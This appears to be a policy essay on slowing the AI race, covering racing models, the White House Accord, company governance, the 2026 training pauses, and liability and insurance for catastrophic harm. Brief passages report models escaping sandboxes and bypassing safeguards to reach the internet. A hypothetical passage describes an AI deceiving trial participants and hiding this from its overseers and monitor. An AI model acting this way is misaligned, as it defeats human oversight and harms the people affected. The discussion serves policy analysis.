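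Requiring more safety research without limiting speed also achieves much less than doing both. If every developer must devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, five times the baseline, the racing developers put the remaining 75% into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on capability research lowers it to 4.1%. The model probably exaggerates how far developers would offset the safety requirement, because it has them leave no computing power for serving customers. They do this only because Gan leaves current revenue out of their calculations.

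Gan also asks how much of the problem comes from the prize and how much from each developer bearing only part of the danger. Replacing the prize first, with a lottery that ignores arrival dates, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the level under the common rule. Making each developer bear all the danger from its own research first cuts the chance to 33%, and removing the prize then accounts for only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A developer that counts a third of the danger behaves as if every gain from speed, including the prize, were three times as large. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap.

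### How far to trust the numbers

None of these figures is an estimate of real risk. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes the 50% research share, and sets κ at whatever value makes racing developers choose that share. So the model can't show that developers are racing, or that a prize is the reason. It does show that, if the inputs are right, impatience and shared danger alone cannot explain such a fast race.

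If full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers that chance to 3.8%. The prize accounts for only 44% of that gap on average, so shared danger becomes the larger cause. The direction of the result stays the same, but a policymaker choosing between prize-sharing and liability, which makes developers bear more of the harm, would want to know which case applies.

The model cannot be fitted for some inputs. If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes developers choose a 50% research share, because each month is so dangerous that hurrying through takeoff becomes attractive. With κ at its original value, developers facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months race even harder and put 95% of their computing power into capability research. The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give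 median estimates of 5% to 10%, but those answers do not assume a full-speed takeoff, for which the estimate should be higher.

A more basic assumption is that time makes AI safer. If developers learned nothing from safety research, a slower takeoff would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow them down. The common rule is also the one that suits developers best. Gan leaves out the benefits of better AI to customers and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

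### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The main American attempt to bring the leading companies together is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord followed several incidents in which models from three of the signatories reached beyond their test environments.

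The accord sets out four layers of control. First, each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to unintended hacking. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that problems get fixed. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator does its own assessment. Fourth, an independent board committee oversees the results.

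The accord has no penalties for companies that ignore it and puts no limit on how fast they develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. It leaves room for later laws, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, since it changes none of the terms in the racing hurdle, and turning the four layers into law wouldn't change them either. Better audits could still make AI safer. If they made safety research 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at the original speed, but developers would respond by racing faster, which would raise it to 66%. A voluntary pledge on speed would break down because each developer would gain by going faster than agreed. A developer that kept the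 pledge alone would achieve only 27% of what a common rule would.

Gan's model may underrate outside audits because it leaves out what competitors learn from them. Fudenberg and Koh's work on pacing finds that an evaluator who tracks internal models can help sustain restraint, but only if rivals learn the results. The accord does not require anyone to publish them, so a small amendment requiring publication could matter more than a fifth layer of control. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could discuss a common pace at these meetings. However, an agreement among competitors to slow down invites antitrust scrutiny, and critics of government intervention warn that it could mainly protect established firms.

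### The case for going faster

Private companies might develop AI too slowly rather than too quickly. If they ignore most of the harm from a catastrophe, they also ignore most of the benefits of success. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to consumers.

Whether developers move too fast or too slowly for society depends on how much risk the extra speed adds. Suppose, with invented figures, that getting advanced AI a month sooner is worth $1 trillion to the world, and the developer keeps 2% of that, or $20 billion. As in the first section's example, a catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion, of which the developer would bear 1%. If saving the month adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, the expected harm is $100 billion. Society gains $900 billion,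 but the developer gains only $19 billion and will not spend more than that to save the month, so development is too slow. If saving the month adds 1.5 points, the expected harm is $1.5 trillion and society loses $500 billion. The developer still gains $5 billion, so development is too fast.

In Gan's model, a month at racing speed has an effect of roughly 1.3 points when the full-speed risk is 25%, and 2 points when it is 75%. Developers have a further commercial reason to move fast, since winning customers from a rival is profitable even when it creates nothing new. Governments don't need faster frontier development to pursue many of the benefits that developers don't capture. They can, for example, pay for medical uses of existing models. Under Gan's common rule, the share of computing power that serves customers rises from 45% to about 95%, though those customers wait longer for more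 capable models.

Delay could also lead to deaths. About 5 million people die each month, and advanced AI might eventually prevent many of those deaths. Even if it prevented all of them from the day it arrived, which is an extreme assumption, the 51 extra months under Gan's common rule would lead to about 255 million deaths, or 3% of the world's population. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the delay would save lives on balance as long as it cut the risk by more than about 3 percentage points. By Gan's figures, the cut would be 21 points in the low-risk case and 69 in the high-risk case.

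The same arithmetic limits how much delay is justified. Each month of delay has to reduce the risk of extinction by at least 0.06 percentage points to justify the lives lost because of it, and by more if the catastrophe would spare most people. A long pause in which researchers learned little would not meet that threshold. Counting future generations would make extinction much worse and so justify a longer delay, but only for people who accept that those lives should count.

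Another proposal is to slow the race by having every developer publish its capability findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and in Gan's model the race would slow to the pace of the common rule. The copying of research that the previous section described as a problem would be useful here. But even a short delay before publication, or any research kept private, would restore part of the prize for getting ahead. Publication would also give the findings to foreign rivals, a channel that Gan leaves out, and to anyone who wanted to use them for an attack. Developers can avoid some of this by disclosing how capable their internal models are without explaining how they built them. That is enough for the mutual monitoring in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it leaves both the prize and the shared danger in place.

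## Company structures and voluntary restraint

A developer that expects this pressure could bind itself in advance, so that its managers cannot trade safety for speed when a rival pulls ahead. Such a commitment does little unless someone other than the managers can enforce it and the managers cannot rewrite it. AI companies have tried four ways of making one.

| Device | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
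|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Stockholders above a minimum holding | The directors together with a majority of stockholder votes |
| Control by a nonprofit (OpenAI) | The nonprofit's board, and two state attorneys general | The nonprofit's board, under the attorneys general's supervision |
| Trust that elects directors (Anthropic) | The trustees, by replacing directors | Under the 2023 terms, a large supermajority of stockholders, even without the trustees' consent |
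| Published safety policy | The company's own board, and in California the attorney general | The company |

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, which requires directors to balance stockholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and the stated purpose. The law doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million, if that is less. The form therefore protects directors who want to spend money on safety but does little to compel such spending.

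A nonprofit parent has more power because it can dismiss the directors. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and rehired him within a week (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*). Nearly all the staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board had the legal authority to remove Altman, but it could not run the company without its employees.

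Safety policies are the easiest form of voluntary restraint to change. A typical policy names thresholds, such as a model's ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards that must be in place before a model crosses them. Since January 2026 California has required large developers to follow the policies they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but a company can amend its policy if it publishes its reasons. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if safeguards fell behind, but it dropped that unilateral promise in its February 2026 revision. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies are therefore freer to proceed with weaker safeguards when their rivals do, which is when a binding promise would matter most.

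### OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company's shares and the sole right to appoint and remove its directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, required the company's directors to consider only its mission, not stockholders' returns, on safety and security issues. A committee of the foundation's board can also halt a release.

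These powers are strong on paper, and public officials can enforce them. But most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The foundation's wealth is also mostly OpenAI stock, so a costly delay would shrink the fund that pays for its charitable work. That gives even a conscientious director a reason to hesitate.

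Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust avoids that conflict because its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. The trust elects a majority of the board, according to Fortune's account of the October 2026 share-offering documents (*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). On almost all other matters, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. Public shareholders get almost no control. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though its terms can change.

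The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote. This could reduce their financial loss from caution. Suppose a delay costs a $1 trillion company 1% of its value, and a founder owns 2% of it. The founder loses $200 million if the delay comes before the gift and $40 million if it comes after. The gift also reduces the founder's loss if recklessness damages the company.

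Anthropic's structure is well suited to resisting investors who want the company to move faster, but it is less clear who would resist the founders if they wanted the same. The trustees could, since a board majority can replace the chief executive, but they have never had to use that power against a popular chief executive, as OpenAI's board did in 2023. The people whom a catastrophe would hurt have no vote under either company's structure.

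### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a model. Axios described this as a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.

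The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. An internal model had bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet, and KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connects the pause to agents' unexpected activity on government websites. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, as an "aspirational north star".

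OpenAI had commercial reasons to pause training, since a company whose models break into other people's systems can expect lawsuits and angry regulators. It was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of OpenAI's Astra model had led the company to close its $200 plan to new subscribers that month. Pausing a training run can free chips for customers, so the pauses may have been less of a sacrifice than they appeared.

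Anthropic's delay is harder to explain in this way, because no incident prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Amodei calls six weeks substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Securing the weights also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so the company would have had reason to pay for that part of the work anyway.

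Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up in its announced six-week pause in pretraining. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and was moving on to the next stage of its normal cycle. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. Audited computing logs of the kind that Dean and Larsen propose would be better evidence.

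Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. It is a shorter version of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

### How much time this buys

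The AI Futures Project ran both measures through its model of AI takeoff. Lifland's (2026) median estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* is that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks.

The model simulates how fast a developer's research advances as AI takes over more of it. Progress depends on researchers, the help they get from AI, and computing power for experiments, and each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Lifland's simulation delays the pretraining run but lets other research continue. Researchers still have their existing AI systems and can keep finding better methods, which the delayed run can use when it starts. But they lose the extra help a newer system would have given them. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay.

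| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait throughout takeoff | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two milestones |
| Capability research capped at 15% of computing power | About a year to the "intelligence explosion" |

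The 14-day wait has a larger effect than the longer training delay because it applies again to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same takeoff model and found that a 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is still small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei had hoped in September for "an extra year or two". Dean and Larsen's cap, in the last row, comes closer to that because it cuts the research itself.

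Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's model Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Even if all research stopped during the waits, they would add only 84 days.

These estimates come from one family of models and have wide margins of error. They also measure only the time gained, not how it is used. If Anthropic spends six weeks making its weights much harder to steal, the benefit could be large even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. But the estimates also leave out what happens if a rival takes the lead. If the next company is three weeks behind, a six-week halt by the leader delays the frontier by three weeks at most.

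### Whether rivals slowed down too

Amodei calls his theory of how restraint spreads a "Race to the Top". In this theory, recruits who choose Anthropic for a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that a company has to stay near the frontier to use it, and that doing so also pushes its rivals to go faster. He also worries that candidates may mention a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other employers a false idea of its importance.

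Some practices seem to have spread. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and the White House accord later recommended similar steps to the whole industry. Recruits can name a practice like this, and rivals can adopt it easily, whereas slowing down would be much harder for them.

The evidence that rivals have slowed down is weak. After Amodei's first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, appeared on 12 September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, according to Parekh. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier. OpenAI stopped training eight days after the essay, but did so because of an incident of its own. Altman had already raised the idea of a coordinated pause with his staff. When Amodei announced the November delay, OpenAI responded the same day with proposals but no matching delay, though one week is too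 short to judge by. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say OpenAI's own graph of pretraining progress shows "remarkable acceleration" over roughly the past year.

The proposals came from Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each successive threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests perplexity as one yardstick:

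Perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that a model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that came next in a text. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better predictors have lower perplexity. A limit would forbid training models below an agreed perplexity until researchers could understand and monitor models well enough.

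Larsen and colleagues think such a limit would help, but less than other ways of slowing down. Pachocki acknowledges that developers' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses progress made after pretraining. A developer could also cheat, for example with a model that never used the letter Z. It could be extremely capable but would predict ordinary text badly, and so stay above the limit. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan raised similar objections on 4 December, but published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. That is a real response from a rival, though it does not include any delay. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, reads the proposal as a fancy way of having no limits, and the word "evolving" does leave room for developers to loosen a limit whenever it starts to constrain them.

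### A common rule or a barrier to entry

In his November essay, Amodei calls for laws as well as voluntary steps. He proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI self-improvement and a wider power to control the pace of frontier AI development. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain.

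The charge has a sound economic basis. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.5% of it, while a start-up with $50 million in revenue spends all of it. Established developers could support such a rule because it harms them less than newcomers. Amodei also backs tighter controls on chip exports, which would hold back Chinese competitors, though he defends the controls on security grounds.

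A more favourable explanation comes from the models in the previous section, in which even a selfish developer can want a common rule. Employees of several frontier developers describe their situation in the same terms. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 of them asked the US government to support international tools for slowing automated AI development, because every company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

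Investors' reaction fits either account. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the November announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, or expected new rules to protect Anthropic's position. The rise may also have been unrelated to the announcement.

The details of a company's proposals are better evidence of its motives. A waiting period falls hardest on the leader, because a company with an older model has nothing new to withhold and gains time to catch up. A company trying to exclude newcomers would be more likely to ask for expensive licences that apply to everyone. Amodei's list includes both a speed limit and testing requirements with fixed costs, so it matters whether Anthropic supports exempting developers far from the frontier. Amodei opposes weakening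 liability law and says that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. One would not expect either position from a company seeking legal protection. Yet The Next Web reported in October that a bill Anthropic had circulated privately in Congress would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording was imprecise and promised to rewrite it, so the next draft will be a useful test. A stronger test would come if Anthropic fell behind and a speed limit on the leaders no longer restricted it. If it wanted a common rule, it would still accept limits on its own attempt to catch up.

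## Liability and insurance for catastrophic harm

Liability law makes companies pay for harm they cause to others, and a company cannot exempt itself from that law the way it can rewrite its own safety policy. Suppose a $1 million safeguard would remove a 1% chance of a $500 million accident. A developer liable for the accident would save $5 million in expected damages by buying the safeguard, so it would buy it even if no one required it to.

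How well liability works depends partly on what victims have to prove. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, which courts often judge by the industry's usual practice. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. In a young industry, the usual practice may not be good enough, and negligence gives a developer little reason to do better than its rivals. Neither rule works well when the harm exceeds what the company can pay.

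### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. The economist Steven Shavell showed that such a company takes too little care, because it ignores the part of the damage that it could never pay for:

Society's expected loss = p × H
Company's expected loss = p × min(H, A)

Here p is the chance of an accident, H is the harm it would do, and A is the most the company can lose. Suppose p is 0.1% and A is $965 billion, Anthropic's value in June according to Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

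| Harm from the accident | Society's expected loss | Company's expected loss | Share the company counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $20 million | $20 million | 100% |
| $965 billion | $965 million | $965 million | 100% |
| $5 trillion | $5 billion | $965 million | 19% |
| $100 trillion | $100 billion | $965 million | 1% |

Society should want a $2 billion safeguard that would prevent the $5 trillion accident, but the company would not buy it. The company also has no financial reason to limit damage that is already more than it could pay for. Cutting the harm from $5 trillion to $2 trillion would save society $3 billion in expectation without saving the shareholders anything.

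Victims would collect much less than $965 billion, because much of an AI company's value lies in its software, staff and expected profits, and little of that might survive a catastrophe. Shareholders would still lose the full amount, so they would still have an incentive to avoid the accident. But they would lose much of it even if nobody sued, so liability adds less to that incentive than the table suggests.

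But the risk of bankruptcy also makes safety slightly cheaper for a company, because it would lose any money it hadn't spent on safety if an accident bankrupted it. With a 0.1% chance of an accident, the discount is only a tenth of a cent per dollar.

Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A company that caused human extinction would never pay damages, because nobody would be left to sue. The law therefore gives it no reason to prevent extinction beyond the wish of its owners and staff to stay alive. A smaller catastrophe could have the same legal effect if it left no working courts, as Weil points out in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024).

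Courts also cannot deal with harm that they don't recognise or can't trace. Weil cites election interference. In another example, Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts people. No court would hold Meta responsible, even though its decision made the accident more likely. Liability therefore does not cover much of the harm that developers do by speeding up a race.

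### Making developers pay for near misses

Weil proposes to charge developers for catastrophic risk when they cause a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. He would combine strict liability with punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation.

In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers and from the AI system that monitors it. The drug causes $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, so compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each of the 100 receives a further $20 million in punitive damages. A developer that expects such awards has a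 reason to look harder for hidden misbehaviour before deployment.

The remedy depends on near misses happening, as Weil concedes. Suppose only one in ten such deployments leads to a near miss. The developer then expects to pay $200 million for a risk that costs society $2 billion. A court could correct for this by raising the award tenfold, to $20 billion. But if only one deployment in a thousand led to a near miss, the award would have to be $2 trillion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. The most dangerous system may also be the least likely to cause a near miss, because it would behave well until it could do serious damage.

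Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. American courts normally award them only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to set them at a high multiple of compensation. In the clinical trial example, the multiple is 200. Weil argues that state courts can change these rules, but he prefers legislation because developers need to know what they would owe before they decide what to build.

Even with a clear statute, the size of an award would be hard to predict. If one side's expert put the risk of catastrophe at 0.02% and the other's at 2%, the award could be anything from $200 million to $20 billion. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has better evidence than a regulator because it can examine a real failure. This is a good answer to people who would rather have regulators write the rules. However, a jury can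 examine only the failures that come to light, and the prospect of a $2 billion award gives a developer a strong reason to hide its failures.

Full liability could also stop developers from doing things that are worth the risk. Suppose a deployment would bring the world $100 billion in benefits and $10 billion in expected harm. If the developer keeps 2% of the benefits, as in Nordhaus's estimate for innovators, it earns $2 billion but pays for all of the expected harm. It would lose $8 billion, so it cancels a project that would have left society $90 billion better off. Weil proposes subsidising the benefits directly through grants, tax credits and prizes, rather than excusing developers from liability. That is the right approach in principle, but it requires the government to measure the benefits as well as the risks.

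Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities. Developers would then pay for some of the risk as soon as they deployed a model, and would have to persuade a more cautious insurer that the model was safe.

### What insurers do about risk

Insurance can make accidents more likely, because a company has less reason to prevent an accident if its insurer will pay for it. This effect is called moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout asks when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Trout works for an AI insurer, so he has a stake in the answer, though his employer did not fund the research.

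Insurers can make the customer pay the first part of any loss, inspect the customer's operations, charge more for higher risks, and refuse to insure anyone who doesn't take certain precautions. Suppose a developer has $1 billion of cover and a 2% annual chance of losing all of it, so a fair premium is $20 million a year. If better security halves the chance and the insurer can verify this, the premium falls by $10 million a year. If the insurer can't verify it, the premium stays the same and the developer gains nothing from the improvement.

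This works well in some industries. In one study Trout cites, American drivers who let their insurers monitor them became 30% safer. Car insurers also funded crash tests long before the federal government did, and lobbied for compulsory airbags. But insurers want to reduce claims, which doesn't always mean reducing harm. Some employment insurers mainly teach companies how to avoid lawsuits, and some cyber insurers hire lawyers who keep damaging evidence out of court. Trout therefore favours clear, strict liability, which leaves less to argue about and makes preventing accidents the cheaper option.

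Commercial insurance is also limited. The largest policies cover a few billion dollars, and Trout estimates that no company could buy more than about $20 billion of cover in total. That is 0.4% of the cost of a $5 trillion catastrophe.

Trout asks whether a $20 billion claim would bankrupt the main AI companies. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay it, while small developers such as Mistral could not. It was less clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic could, but Trout used valuations from 2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion. Anthropic now has $965 billion to lose. If an insurer added $20 billion to that, the two together would take into account $985 million of society's $5 billion expected loss, barely more than the $965 million Anthropic would take into account alone.

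Trout concludes that insurance could do little about judgment-proofness at the largest developers, and that other problems matter more, mainly the race for market share and the neglect of research that rivals can copy. Developers also share a reputation, so one company's accident could turn the public against all of them, and they may expect a government rescue. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident. Trout asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents.

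His guess that they wouldn't is plausible, but it is only a guess. The ranking also applies mainly to accidents that someone could insure. Every developer is still judgment-proof against a catastrophe that costs trillions, and this remains a large problem even though insurance is too small to solve it.

### A mutual insurer for frontier developers

If the inspections matter more than the insurance money, a government could make insurance compulsory mainly to create a good inspector. Trout proposes requiring it only for the few frontier developers and only for specific catastrophes. Each developer would need roughly $2 billion of cover or more, and the policy would have to include events that insurers usually exclude, such as attacks with biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure.

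Developers could not meet the requirement through captives, which are insurance companies they own. If they could, Google and Microsoft would use the captives they already have, and no outsider would examine their systems.

Ordinary insurers probably would not sell such policies. Based on conversations with people in the industry, Trout expects a few insurers to offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, or $18 million to $30 million for a $300 million policy. He expects the market to fail above about $500 million.

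He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. If they refused, the government would make existing insurers sell the cover jointly, probably at a higher price. A mutual's members pay for one another's accidents, so each has a reason to monitor the others. They could also fund safety research together, and the mutual could borrow engineers from some members to assess other members' models.

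A mutual insurer might create something close to a common rule by refusing to cover any member that moved faster than an agreed pace. But the companies voting on that pace would be competing with each other, and together they would bear only the first $2 billion of losses from each accident, about 0.2% of Anthropic's value. They could also use the membership conditions to keep newcomers out.

Under a negligence rule, a monopoly insurer would have another reason to set lax standards. If courts judge care by the industry's usual practice, raising that practice exposes every member to more claims. Trout acknowledges this and recommends strict liability partly because of it. A regulator would probably still have to approve the mutual's standards, so the proposal works better alongside regulation than in place of it.

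### Insurers retreat from AI

Insurers are moving away from this kind of cover. Many businesses had assumed that their general liability policies covered AI because the policies did not mention it. Insurers can now exclude it with standard wording from ISO, part of the data company Verisk. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three exclusions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI. Another removes only the personal and advertising part, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products and finished work. A lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes told Jergler that more and more insurers are filing with state regulators to use the exclusions. Filing is only a first step, but she expects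 many insurers to adopt them soon.

In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) treats the retreat as a problem for the economy. Writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, he proposes four policies to build an insurance market that would speed up the use of AI. His goal differs from Trout's. Better cover for everyday errors would help a hospital or a bank adopt AI but would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

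In the documents for its share offering, Anthropic told investors that its insurance policies may not provide "sufficient coverage" for the harm an AI incident could do, and that no single insurer may have the capacity to cover it, according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) mentions insurers' lack of expertise as a further limit. Such documents list many remote risks, so the warning is poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but it is consistent with Trout's ceiling.

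Insurance has already fallen short for a loss much smaller than a catastrophe. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026). The company also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other people's losses without limit.

### Lessons from nuclear power, terrorism and cyberattacks

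Nuclear power shows how a government can create insurance that the market won't supply. American utilities would not build reactors without affordable cover, which insurers would not sell. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what a nuclear operator could owe, required it to carry insurance up to that limit, and left larger losses to the government. Insurers pooled their money to form what is now American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects reactors and charges more for those that do badly.

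These insurers judged the risk well. A 1981 study that Trout cites inferred from their premiums that they expected one serious accident in every 400 years of running a reactor. A government-commissioned report had estimated one in every 20,000. In 1992, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate.

Insurance did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Since 1975 the law had required every operator to help pay for a major accident at any other operator's reactor, but payment was due only after the event, and operators did little to police one another. After the accident they set up an inspection body and a mutual insurer, which uses the inspection results to set premiums. Trout credits these two with much of the industry's later improvement, though federal regulators could also take away an operator's licence. AI developers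 might set up similar bodies before a disaster, although the nuclear industry did so only after one.

Weil rejects Price-Anderson as a model for AI because it limits liability. Engineers know how to make a reactor safe, so regulators could require safety even though operators did not bear the full risk. Nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so developers need a reason to keep looking for better methods. Trout would accept a high limit because he doubts that companies take much more care once the possible loss is large enough. If he is wrong, a limit would weaken companies' incentive to take care. A $20 billion limit would protect a $965 billion company from up to 98% of what it could otherwise lose in court.

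Terrorism is a closer match for the misuse of AI, because the insured company does not choose whether an attack happens. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks that month cost them $32.5 billion, and many stopped offering the cover. The price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which required insurers to offer terrorism cover and promised federal help with the largest losses. The Act kept insurance available, but available insurance does not by itself prevent attacks, and insurers generally find it hard to reduce losses that criminals cause on purpose.

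Cyber insurance is the most discouraging precedent, because insurers have made money without doing much for security. The 2017 NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion worldwide, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32 cents in claims per dollar of premium that year, partly because they excluded the worst cases. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose criticisms Trout discusses, argue that cyber insurers struggle to tell well-defended companies from badly defended ones, and so set prices largely by company size and industry. Insurers did push customers to adopt some basic precautions, such as a second proof of identity at login.

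AI changes faster than network security, and AI insurers would have less data on past losses. Trout replies that even crudely priced premiums can help. Premiums that rise with the scale of a developer's operations discourage it from expanding too fast, even if the insurer cannot judge how careful the developer is. Such a premium works much like a tax, which a government could collect without an insurer.

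### Putting a price on a disaster that has not happened

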